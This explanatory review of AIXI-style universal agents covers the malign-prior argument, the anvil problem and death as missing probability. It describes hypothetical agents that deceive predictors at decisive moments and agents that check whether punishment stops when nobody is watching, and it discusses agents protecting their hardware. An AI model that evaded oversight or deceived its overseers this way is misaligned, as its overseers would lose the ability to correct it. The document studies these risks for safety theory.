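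Before each action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps for every action it could take, assuming it then continues to act as usual. The predictions come from a Bayesian mixture, as in Solomonoff induction, but the hypotheses are about future reward rather than percepts. With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it picks an action at random. As its predictions improve, so do its choices, which in turn improves the future it is predicting. Because the reward over H steps is known only H steps later, AIQI rotates through a set of predictors so that each one's results arrive before its next turn.

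Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 its gap from the optimum eventually stays within any margin above ε. The designer can make ε as small as desired. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions require AIQI to look at least 66 steps ahead, distinguish at least 1,000 levels of reward and explore on at most one step in a thousand. Some gap remains because AIQI never stops exploring.

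The theorem has a grain-of-truth condition, which requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its future rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's behaviour and hence on its predictions. Kim and Lee show that hypotheses with access to a reflective oracle can satisfy this condition.

AIQI doesn't solve the problem of traps. At every step it has a fixed chance of taking any given action at random, so it will keep repeating every short sequence of actions for as long as it survives. With two actions and an exploration rate of one in a thousand, it takes the worse action by chance once every 2,000 steps on average, so it will not survive long if that action is always fatal.

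AIXI also has an advantage when the data come from another agent's behaviour. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy can become optimal after watching a given policy act in a class of environments, AIXI will too. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail to do so. From such data, AIQI learns how much reward follows an action when the other agent makes all the later choices, which may be a poor guide to what AIQI could achieve by making those choices itself.

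### AIXI as a relative standard

Leike and Hutter wrote that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI" if we regard it as a theory of intelligence that is relative to the choice of universal Turing machine.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI might develop beyond human level. The report comes mainly from Google DeepMind, and its authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau. It similarly places AI systems on a scale of intelligence given by Υ, with AIXI as the upper limit that real systems can only approach. It claims only that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward under the universal prior, not that it earns the most reward in every environment.

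The bad priors are consistent with this claim, but they show that each machine has its own upper limit, reached by a different agent, and that some of these agents are foolish by any ordinary standard. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much relevant data as possible and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

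Data from other agents would help the dogmatic agent. A record of someone departing from π and still receiving rewards would refute the twins in which that departure is punished. But a universal prior also contains twins in which the punishment begins only after the record ends. The record cannot refute these, and their weight again depends on the machine.

*AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, offers a more ambitious defence. It presents the theory of AIXI as the right framework for stating the supposed limitations precisely, and predicts that many of them can be repaired within the theory or will not arise in practice. Thompson sampling and Inq support the prediction about repairs, since both use the theory's own tools to fix AIXI's lack of exploration.

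The theorem about traps limits what any repair can achieve, whether or not the agent uses Solomonoff induction. If some mistakes are fatal, no agent can be sure of both finding everything worth having and surviving the search. It has to leave some actions untried, and it can choose which ones only by relying on its own prior or a mentor's. The choice of prior is almost harmless for a predictor that uses Solomonoff induction, but it matters more for an agent that wants to survive, because that agent cannot test every belief it starts with.

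## Hypotheses that contain agents with aims of their own

A dogmatic prior misleads an agent because someone built a strange machine. In a 2016 blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the prior of an ordinary machine could be dangerous too. Some short programs compute whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent life, which may want to influence anyone who makes decisions with the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a longer version of the argument and gave it its usual name.

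This is not a theorem. It compares the lengths of programs that nobody has written, so much of the dispute is about estimates.

### How a simulated civilisation could steer a prediction

Solomonoff induction penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so the shortest program for an output can produce it very indirectly. Xu imagines a version of Python in which every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type exec the long way and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, these short programs would bypass them. In Christiano's argument, a simulated universe has the same role as exec.

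The argument's first assumption is that a short program can produce intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for choosing which cell to read, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess. The smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 live cells, but that is little evidence of how many it takes to produce a civilisation.

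The inhabitants must also learn that they could affect a predictor. A long-lived civilisation might discover that its physics is simple and infer that programs computing its universe have a high weight in the universal prior. Each program also needs an output channel, a rule that turns some part of the universe into bits. Simple rules have the most weight, so the inhabitants could place a message in the parts of the universe that simple rules turn into bits.

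They would then have to get the predictor to rely on their output. They would search for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision, work out what data the predictor there has received, and copy those data into the channel. At the decisive moment they would send a false bit. Xu argues that "predict correctly, then lie" need not take more bits to specify than "predict correctly", because the program doesn't specify the lie. It contains only laws of physics, a starting state and an output rule, and the inhabitants think of the plan themselves.

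The predictor also weighs this program against one that computes our universe and reads the predictor's data from it. As long as both fit the data, the shorter program gets more weight.

### The cost of locating the observer

To predict what a particular camera will record, a program that perfectly simulates our universe must also specify where the camera is, when the recording starts and how the camera's physical state becomes bits. This can add many bits to the program. Christiano gives the example of a file on a hard drive, where the program would have to read the magnetisation of a small piece of metal as it moves through space. A civilisation that wants its message read can instead use whichever channel takes the fewest bits to describe.

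The inhabitants save more bits through what Christiano calls the "anthropic update". They can gain only where a predictor uses a machine on which their universe has a short description and the decision matters, so they can ignore all other data. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10. The honest program does not save these bits, because Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data come from a place where someone is making predictions.

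The figures in this table are invented to show how the accounting works.

| Part of the description | Honest program | Program with manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state of the simulated universe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Output channel | 150 bits | 40 bits |
| Inhabitants decide to try and guess the channel correctly | none | 30 bits |
| Choice of this predictor from about a billion targets | none | 30 bits |
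| Total | 350 bits | 300 bits |

The manipulators' program doesn't include our laws of physics, because its inhabitants discover our universe by searching through simple universes. With these numbers, their program outweighs the honest one by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion. But if they had 2^90 targets instead of 2^30, their total would rise to 360 bits, and the honest program would outweigh theirs by a factor of about 1,000.

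Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because the manipulators also have to locate our planet. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), he accepts that they have an advantage in doing so. Solomonoff induction does not assume where its data comes from. The source could be the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the program that correctly models our world must use bits to point to a robot's sensor. The manipulators care only about decision-makers, so their hypothesis does not have to encode most of that information. Wyeth reduces the question to whether the physics of the manipulators' universe takes more bits to describe than a pointer to our predictor, and does not claim to know the answer.

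### What the convergence theorem allows

If the honest program is 350 bits long, the theorem limits the expected total squared error to about 121. A confident and completely wrong prediction adds only 1 to this total, so the theorem does not rule out a lie. If the two programs in the table were the only ones left, the predictor would give the true bit a probability of about 2^(−50) at the decisive moment. Bayes' rule would permanently eliminate the manipulators' program once that bit arrived, but an agent might already have taken an irreversible action because of the false prediction.

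In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter relied on the error bounds to rule out hypotheses with goals of their own. Another replied that such hypotheses can stay well within the bounds by choosing when to be wrong, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post that proved otherwise. The second commenter also pointed out that a hypothesis could make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to take. A false threat of this kind would keep the agent from taking the action that would refute it, as a dogmatic prior does.

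More data does help in the long run. Leike states that Solomonoff's prior "merges strongly" with every computable measure, which means that its probabilities converge for the whole future and not only for the next bit. For a deterministic source, this happens because every program that has been right so far but will go wrong later is ruled out at its first error. The combined weight of the remaining programs of this kind therefore shrinks to zero, and eventually falls below the weight of a program that always predicts correctly.

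But that could take a very long time. A number like 10^100 takes only a few symbols to write, so a short program can wait longer than any real agent will exist.

Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argued that the manipulators' weight need not decline as the data grows. After each decisive moment passed, they could stop the simulation and start another from an undisturbed copy of the predictor's world. Wyeth answers that a complete hypothesis must also specify the moment of intervention, and few moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 2^20 moments can have a description shorter than 20 bits, which is less than one in a million of the first 2^40 steps. The predictor should learn that interventions are rare. Wyeth concedes that it would learn this slowly, and that the possibility of an intervention could influence it for many years, especially around important moments.

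### Whether the inhabitants could find the channel and the predictor

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a long critique that Christiano answered in detail, questions whether the inhabitants could control their output at all. It considers a machine that computes a universe on its work tapes and prints on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants never see what the machine has printed. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one prints a 0.

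Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know which machine they are in. Many programs compute the same universe with different output rules, and the inhabitants need to control only enough of them. Suppose they want someone who has seen the sequence x to expect a 1 next. They send x followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. Any output rule that decodes x correctly also decodes the final 1 correctly. A rule that swaps the two frequencies flips every bit, so its output fails to match x from the first bit, and the predictor discards that program long before it has to predict the bit after x.

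This is a good answer to the worry about swapped symbols. How much weight belongs to the channels that a civilisation could guess is a harder question, and the critic offered rough estimates in bits:

| Requirement | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The channel has printed nothing before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess the channel well | 40 | 18–150 |
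| They decide to copy data that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie at a decisive moment | 5 | 1–12 |

These add up to 96 bits. The critic compared this total with the length of a third program, which contains no inhabitants. It applies the anthropic update directly, by predicting as the universal prior would if the data were known to matter to a decision-maker. The critic estimated its length at about 30 bits. Both programs need the same number of additional bits to pick out our data, so the harmless one is 66 bits shorter. The critic later lowered the estimate for guessing the channel to about 25 bits, which reduces the difference to 51.

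Christiano thought it "extremely likely" that the comparison goes the other way. A program that searches many worlds for important predictions must define "important prediction". He expected that a search for some simpler pattern, which a civilisation could produce on purpose, would take fewer bits. Neither side wrote out such a program, and the critic's ranges are wide enough to allow either result.

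Another difficulty is that the universal prior is uncomputable. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the inhabitants of a computable universe can neither use the prior nor simulate anyone who does. They can simulate only people who use some computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour programs that give answers quickly, so a program that has to evolve a civilisation first would get little weight. The inhabitants therefore could not influence the practical substitutes, which they could understand, and would not understand the universal prior well enough to benefit from influencing it.

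One reply was that understanding a decision-maker does not require a complete simulation. For example, an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust. nostalgebraist answered that a small departure from an ideal sometimes changes the result completely. Air flowing past a wing forms a thin boundary layer, and a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces wrong however thin the layer is. The expert example shows that rough knowledge can be enough to manipulate someone, but the inhabitants have the much harder task of reproducing every bit of a distant predictor's data.

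### Whether they would have a motive

The inhabitants would never find out whether their plan had worked. The critic adds that if they believe someone is running their program to make predictions, they should expect lying to kill them, because the simulation would end after their first wrong bit.

Christiano answers that nobody is running all these programs. The system he has in mind reasons about the universal prior, so the programs' inhabitants are "imagined or reasoned about" and there is no simulation to end. But this makes their motive harder to explain. Their choices could then affect the predictor only because it reasons correctly about what they would choose, and decision theorists disagree about whether that gives anyone a reason to act. Christiano expected many people to disagree with him mainly on this point, and he was himself most uncertain about whether any advanced civilisation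 would want to influence the predictor.

He argued that the attempt could at least take few resources. A civilisation with only a 1 per cent chance of trying would lose about 7 bits of weight. If the manipulators outweighed the honest program by 1,000 to 1, halving their weight would reduce their share only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. The critic's last two estimates, which total 20 bits, imply that about one civilisation in a million would try. Christiano called this figure "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible".

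Civilisations with opposing aims might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with a hypothesis's length that the simplest civilisation may dominate, and that a hundred equal rivals could each try to influence the predictor with a probability of 1 per cent. That arrangement requires the rivals to predict one another, which Wyeth considers an obstacle because no computable civilisation can compute the universal prior on which its rivals' influence depends.

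### Penalising slow programs

Since the manipulators need enormous amounts of computation, a natural remedy is a speed prior, which penalizes long running times. The idea is associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In the version Xu describes, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so a program's weight halves each time its running time doubles. A program that takes 10^100 steps gets an extra penalty of 332 bits, far more than the 50-bit lead in the invented example.

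Penalizing slow programs also penalizes the correct one, because a full simulation of our universe is extremely slow too. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that a strict time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis. The dominant program would then have to be a shortcut, such as an approximate model of the camera's surroundings or an efficient method of induction. That program might be harmless, but its dominance would no longer come from describing the world correctly.

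*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a hypothesis could also take a shortcut, by reasoning about what an alien civilisation would probably do without simulating it. A commenter there doubted that this would save much time, because the reasoner would still have to work out which bits the aliens would send. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could be malign. The quickest way to do a task may be to search for a method and then use it. Finding a very fast method can take more time than the method saves, so the quickest program overall may use a slower one. That method could use the extra time to pursue other aims.

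### Making the observer easier to find

A review published with Xu's post argues that any powerful agent must favour simple explanations, so a different measure of simplicity will not remove the danger. It attributes the danger to hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. Under this setup, a program that straightforwardly models the physical world must also specify how to extract the agent's data from it, which makes the program longer. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the argument for the danger does not depend on Solomonoff induction.

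One remedy would be to build the anthropic update into the predictor, so that it starts from the assumption that it is a computer making an important prediction. If this reduced the bits needed to specify the honest program's output channel from 150 to 30 in the example, the program's total would fall to 230 bits, 70 fewer than the manipulators' total.

*Some problems with making induction benign* describes how aliens could respond. They could build real planets that resemble Earth, which it calls "zoos", and put real predictors on them with the same data as ours. Most predictors with those data would then be in zoos, so a predictor that estimated which of them it was would have to give serious weight to being in a zoo. A commenter considered this entirely rational if the aliens really had built the zoos. The predictor could give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the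 universe, but it would then have to determine which parts of the universe matter before it had learned much about the universe.

Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", partly because the manipulators have so many obstacles to overcome and partly because any real robot would have to use an approximation. But he takes the argument for malignity more seriously than he once did, because the universal prior assigns a low probability to Solomonoff induction running inside a robot. Its doing so would therefore look like a coincidence in need of an explanation, which the manipulators can supply.

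## An agent that believes it stands outside the world

AIXI plans as if nothing that happens in the world could change how it makes decisions. It could learn to predict a laboratory in great detail, including the computer that runs AIXI, and still not expect its own thinking to end if that computer were destroyed. Yudkowsky and Bensinger consider this a basic flaw in any agent built on Solomonoff induction. Hutter and other defenders of AIXI doubt that this would cause much trouble in practice.

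### The Cartesian boundary

Critics call the separation between agent and world a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. In AIXI's mathematics the boundary has a precise form. A policy π and an environment ν take turns, and each step multiplies the probability of the history by two factors:

π(action | history) × ν(percept | history, action)

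The environment can influence later actions by adding percepts to the history, which the policy π takes as input. But Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without suspecting that the game is simulating the player.

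*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the clean separation between agent and environment as the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning. The assumption does no harm to a chess program, because no move on the board can damage the computer. A robot's processor, however, is in the same room as the objects the robot handles, and it warms the room and draws power without the robot choosing these effects.

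AIXI's planning depends on the boundary between agent and world. When it calculates the value of an action, it assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step in its planning window. *Anvil Problem*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that AIXI assumes this even when the action would predictably destroy the machine that has to choose.

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, has the same boundary, so the boundary does not result from AIXI's incomputability. It also differs from dualism about minds, the view that physics cannot explain conscious experience. AIXI's equations don't mention consciousness, and AIXI could correctly predict what a drug does to a human brain, provided that physics is computable. A human dualist can also abandon dualism, whereas AIXI cannot abandon the boundary, because it is part of the form of every hypothesis AIXI considers.

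Bensinger said that AIXI can consider every way the world might objectively be, but not every way it might itself be located in that world. He was discussing *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI called Xia.

### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". Suppose engineers somehow obtain a computer powerful enough to run AIXI, put it in a robot and reward it for scientific discoveries. The robot does so well that they let it design its own experiments. It has never tried dropping an anvil on the metal case that holds its processor.

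What AIXI would expect to see next depends on its history. Bensinger suggests that an AIXI that has always operated in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that grit on the camera lens blurs its view, it might expect a smashed camera to give a clearer picture. It might even expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is out of the way.

These expectations seem absurd for an agent that is supposed to be the best possible learner. Bensinger argues that they arise because Solomonoff induction looks for the shortest program that prints the observations so far, and a program that will stop printing is longer than one that won't. Suppose a 500-bit program has reproduced everything AIXI has seen. A version that stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions to detect the event and halt. If these take 30 bits, the stopping version has about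 a billionth of the weight of the original.

Under Bayes' rule, more data cannot change the odds between the two programs, because both have predicted the past equally well. Every program that predicted an earlier end has already failed, because the agent is still receiving percepts. Only the end of all observation would favour a stopping program, and the agent will not be there to learn from it.

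Bensinger sometimes claims that AIXI is certain it cannot die. This is wrong for AIXI as Hutter defined it, because its mixture includes programs that stall and never produce another percept. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that, when the agent chooses whether to drop the anvil, these programs have too little weight to stop it.

A commenter on the dialogue disputed the weaker claim too. Suppose a program simulates the laboratory and prints whatever signal reaches the end of the camera's cable. When the simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, the signal disappears and the program prints zeros from then on, without needing extra instructions. A program that went on showing the laboratory would need an exception to its physics, which would make it longer. Another commenter objected that every program to which AIXI gives serious weight already has to pick out AIXI's hardware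 in order to find its percepts there. The first commenter replied that AIXI can learn this connection from data, whereas the exception would be false.

The first commenter seems to be right about the camera, but the anvil in the story falls on the processor. The camera may survive and keep sending pictures, and the program will keep printing them. The program also takes AIXI's actions as an input, so it can keep moving the robot's arm in response to those actions even though no working processor is left to choose them. In such a model, the processor had no role in choosing the actions even before it was crushed.

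Xia offers a simpler counterexample. A predictor that sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will give high weight to a program that continues with 2 and then prints 0 forever, so a universal predictor can expect an endless blank that it has never seen. Bensinger answers that an agent about to walk off a cliff has a complicated set of memories rather than a countdown, and in those memories every run of zeros has eventually ended and every punishment has stopped. He compares predicting death to being repeatedly burned and cut, in implausible ways, while trying to make toast one morning. Nobody would conclude from those injuries that another attempt will make the universe cease to exist.

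### Attempts to patch the agent

Xia's first proposal is to let AIXI observe its own hardware. A scanner could report the state of each transistor in its computer as a 0 or a 1. With enough of this data, AIXI would learn how its body works and how the state of its circuits correlates with its behaviour. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would predict the scanner's output well. But it would still plan on the assumption that its future actions will follow from its full memory of the past. Its predictions of the scanner's output don't enter that part of the calculation, so it would keep this assumption however badly the transistors that store the memory were damaged.

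Hutter has suggested that a human could watch AIXI and control its rewards, and Xia proposes using this control to teach it caution. The trainer would lower the reward a little whenever AIXI lifts an anvil above its head, or raise the reward as AIXI backs away from a volcano. AIXI would then avoid these dangers without understanding death.

Training like this can fail when a task requires the agent to work close to danger. An AIXI that is curing cancer can stay away from cliffs, but one that rescues mountain climbers has to go near the edge without ever stepping off. The agent also learns which dangers its trainers recognise. If it predicts that they will overlook an exotic threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid the threat.

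Small punishments may also be too weak. Suppose that AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 per step for the next 10,000 steps, and has learned in training that a fall loses it ten steps of reward, or 5 in total. It also gives a weight of one in 500 to the hypothesis that it would receive a reward of 1 per step after reaching the bottom of the cliff. If that hypothesis is true, jumping earns about 5,000 extra, so the hypothesis adds about 10 to the expected value of jumping. This is more than the expected loss of 5, so AIXI jumps. Bensinger estimates that a reliable deterrent might have to be as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, in which case avoiding the punishment might dominate everything it does.

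AIXI could also notice that it is punished only when someone's hand is near the button. A good Bayesian agent would then have reason to check whether the punishments stop when nobody is watching. AIXI would find that they do the first time it approached the cliff unsupervised.

Xia also suggests giving the programs a third symbol, 2, that stands for death. Programs could still print ordinary percepts after a 2, so Xia removes every program that does. This is equivalent to adding programs that halt, and Bensinger again answers that an agent that has seen only 0s and 1s will give most of its weight to programs that print more of them, because a program with a special rule for printing 2s is longer.

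One of Xia's more unusual suggestions is to put AIXI through a simulated hell before switching on its body, so that it will fear returning there if the body is destroyed. Bensinger expects a false belief of this kind to lead to other false beliefs. If AIXI tested the belief and found it false, the fear would disappear. If the fear were strong enough to prevent all testing, it might also frighten AIXI away from harmless things. Xia also suggests deleting every hypothesis in which high rewards follow a sign of imminent death, but this requires a list of all the camera images an agent might see just before it dies.

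Xia finally argues that AIXI already contains a better reasoner. Any naturalistic agent Bensinger could build would be computable, so some program in AIXI's mixture reasons just as that agent would, and AIXI will come to rely on that program if it predicts better. Bensinger replies that AIXI gives more weight to programs only for predicting percepts. For every program that correctly models its own mortality, there are shorter ones that have made the same predictions so far but predict that life goes on, and AIXI could tell them apart only by experiencing death.

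### The specialist's reply

Three AIXI specialists, whom Bensinger left anonymous, commented on drafts of his argument, and one rejected most of it. This specialist imagined AIXI running on a "fantastic chip" in a robot with sensors, motors and a receiver for rewards, and asked what AIXI would fail to learn.

On this account, there is no real difference between the end of all observations and an endless series of identical ones. We could treat a dead robot as seeing "black" at every step and receiving a fixed reward, possibly the worst one. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable rule for when this happens, so AIXI can represent everything about death that matters for its decisions, even if it has no concept of its own non-existence.

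The specialist grants that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but doubts that people can either. People can learn how their observations and rewards depend on their past actions, and AIXI does the same. It might not know that dropping an anvil on itself is bad until it has done so, but this is true of any learner facing a danger unlike anything in its experience, and knowing its own algorithm would not help.

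The remedy is to supervise the agent, as parents supervise children. One reader of the dialogue remarked that without supervision, their children would long since have maimed or killed themselves by this kind of mistake. The specialist thought AIXI might be easier to bring up than a teenager, because it explores no more than its beliefs justify. AIXI is not guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment, which is "a blessing" here, since an agent with that guarantee has to keep trying dangerous things. A pessimistic variant, which acts as if the worst plausible hypothesis were true, might be easier still to control, though it would need some pushing to do anything.

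This reply answers the charge that AIXI cannot represent death, but it is less successful against the charge that AIXI will misjudge when death is likely. Bensinger accepts that every reasoner has trouble predicting new experiences, and that nobody can predict in detail the effect of a drug they have never taken. But people can see what the drug does to others and conclude that it will probably do the same to them, because they regard themselves as one mind among many. When an AIXI watches an anvil crush an identical robot, its own percepts continue. It has learned what crushed robots look like, but it still needs a reason to connect this to its own future percepts.

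The central question is whether ordinary induction can give an agent a reason to protect the machines it runs on. A commenter imagined an AIXI running on machines in several cities that share all their data. Whenever one machine is destroyed, the images from its city go blank and AIXI's actions there stop having any effect. A good predictor should infer that losing the last machine would make everything go blank. Another reader doubted that AIXI would see the machines as itself rather than as useful allies. The commenter replied that this makes no difference, because an agent that cannot reach its goals without the machines has enough reason to protect them.

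The example shows that an agent can learn to protect its hardware while still assuming a boundary between itself and the world. But it works because the surviving machines can record what happens after a loss. A robot with a single processor can't observe what happens after its own destruction, so it has to generalize from similar cases. How well it does so depends on what it has seen and how its prior weighs the alternatives. Nobody has proved whether AIXI would drop the anvil.

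### Human dualists and people who feel no pain

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. For centuries, people believed they had souls separate from their bodies, and they mostly got along fine. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with him, Hutter expects AIXI to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person writing can see their own hand. The model would cover all of AIXI's hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices.

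That exception is important, because it is the part that the anvil hits.

The comparison with people is also weak because human dualists do not rely on their theory of the soul to keep them alive. They feel pain when they damage their bodies, and they have an evolved fear of heights and fire that arguments about the afterlife do not remove. Religious people wear helmets on building sites and go to hospital when they are ill. The early Church also had to declare suicide a sin, perhaps because a quick death after baptism looked like a reliable route to heaven.

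People born unable to feel pain lack this protection, and they can injure themselves badly even when they understand what death is. Some have blinded themselves by poking their eyes to see how others would react, or have died after jumping from a roof to impress their friends. Others walk on an injured foot until the sores become infected and surgeons have to amputate. These cases weaken Hutter's comparison because they suggest that a belief in the soul was never what kept dualists safe. They also suggest that an accurate view of one's own body does not prevent such accidents, contrary to Bensinger's argument that people avoid dropping anvils on their heads because they reason as part of nature. Pain seems to be a large part of why people avoid such injuries.

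A designer can give AIXI something like pain. Any real-world version of AIXI needs a mechanism that produces its rewards, and sensors in the robot's body could lower the reward whenever something strains or heats it. AIXI would start to avoid such events long before it knew what the signal meant. Pain sensors would not protect it from hazards that destroy it at once or that the sensors can't detect, so it would still need supervision while it learned about those. Some defenders expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to protect its hardware without any pain signal, once it knows enough about how the hardware affects its rewards.

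### Death as missing probability

The universal prior already contains something that looks like a chance of death. Because some programs stall, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the missing amount is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets L as the probability that the agent dies at this step. If the environment returns no percept, the policy has no input and the agent can take no further action.

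They then proved a version of the specialist's point. Their proof starts with any environment that has missing probability and constructs a second one that assigns the missing amount to a "death percept", which repeats forever and carries a reward of 0. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the two sums differ only in terms multiplied by zero. An agent that maximises reward will therefore act as if death were an endless series of zero rewards, even though its designers never specified that value.

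Raising or lowering every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change what a reinforcement learning agent does. Because of the hidden zero, it can reverse the agent's preference between living and dying. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.8 at each.

| How rewards are set | Total reward for living | Total reward for dying now |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 8 | 0 |
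| Lowered by 1, so between −1 and 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Lowered by 1, including the death percept | −2 | −10 |

Martin and colleagues proved the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. In the third row, an explicit death percept, whose reward shifts with all the others, restores the normal behaviour.

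They suggest that designers could exploit this. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, which might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. They call the idea tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger. Let μ be a risky environment, and let its safe twin be the same environment with the missing probability divided among the percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. At every step the agent survives, the safe twin assigns the percept at least as high a probability as μ does. The odds of μ against its twin therefore never rise, and they fall each time the agent survives a step that carried a risk of death under μ.

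For example, suppose that μ carries a 1 per cent risk of death at every step, and that AIXI considers only μ and its twin, with equal initial weight. Its initial estimate of the risk is 0.5 per cent. After 100 steps, the odds of μ have fallen to 0.99^100, or about 0.37 to 1, and the estimated risk is 0.27 per cent. After 1,000 steps, the estimate is below one in two million. The true risk is still 1 per cent, so an agent that survives this long has been extremely lucky, but it treats its survival as evidence of safety.

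Martin and colleagues proved that in every computable environment, whatever the true risk of death, AIXI's estimate of that risk tends to zero on the sequence of actions it actually takes. Their proof applies the convergence bound for Solomonoff induction to the safe twin instead of the true source. If the risk is constant, the agent will almost certainly die before its estimate reaches this limit, but the estimate starts drifting down once the agent survives its first risk.

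This gives a rigorous version of one half of Bensinger's argument, that past data never favour an ending. The other half, about program length, also has some support. Adding a fixed set of instructions to a program for a computable risky environment turns it into a program for the safe twin, so the twin's program need never be much longer. Turning the safe twin's program back into the risky one requires instructions that specify which events are fatal, and these could take any number of bits.

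The conclusion changes for actions that AIXI avoids. Martin and colleagues consider an environment with one safe action and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. If AIXI starts with a strong enough suspicion that jumping is deadly, it never jumps. The suspicion can then last forever, because the hypotheses that jumping is deadly and that it is harmless predict the percepts from the safe action equally well. AIXI becomes certain that it will not die, but continues to believe that it would die if it jumped. It could become convinced that it was immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

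An AIXI like this would leave the anvil alone, but only because of a belief that comes from its prior and has never been tested. With a different universal machine, it could expect a reward under the anvil instead. Its safety depends on untested beliefs about the actions it avoids, and the same kind of beliefs can trap an AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Reading L as a chance of death is also open to doubt. A program that stalls after the anvil lands may have modelled a crushed processor, or it may contain an endless loop. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

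One proposal is to treat the missing probability as ignorance. If the mixture gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, the missing 0.2 comes from stalled programs that have made no prediction, and it could belong to any percept. The agent's belief is then a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, which contains every way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures.

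An agent with such a belief needs a rule for choosing actions, and Wyeth and Hutter study one based on the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive probabilities. For a non-negative utility, it takes the guaranteed probability of reaching at least a given utility level and integrates it over all levels. In their setting, the result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set. The agent therefore assumes that the missing probability leads to the least rewarding future available.

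When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give every policy the same value, because the worst future is an endless series of zeros, which is what the death reading assumes. The readings differ when 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment stops before delivering it. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on.

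| Policy | Value if missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the stop means death, the agent loses all later rewards, and action 1 is the better choice. If the stop means only that the agent doesn't know what comes next, the agent assumes that the world continues and gives a reward of at least 1 per step, the lowest possible reward, so it prefers action 2. An agent that treats death as ignorance will keep choosing actions that risk death.

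The ignorance reading does remove the odd effect of negative rewards. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst future gives a reward of −1 at every step, so an agent that plans for it has no reason to seek an action that makes its programs stall. Lowering every reward by the same amount lowers the value of every policy equally.

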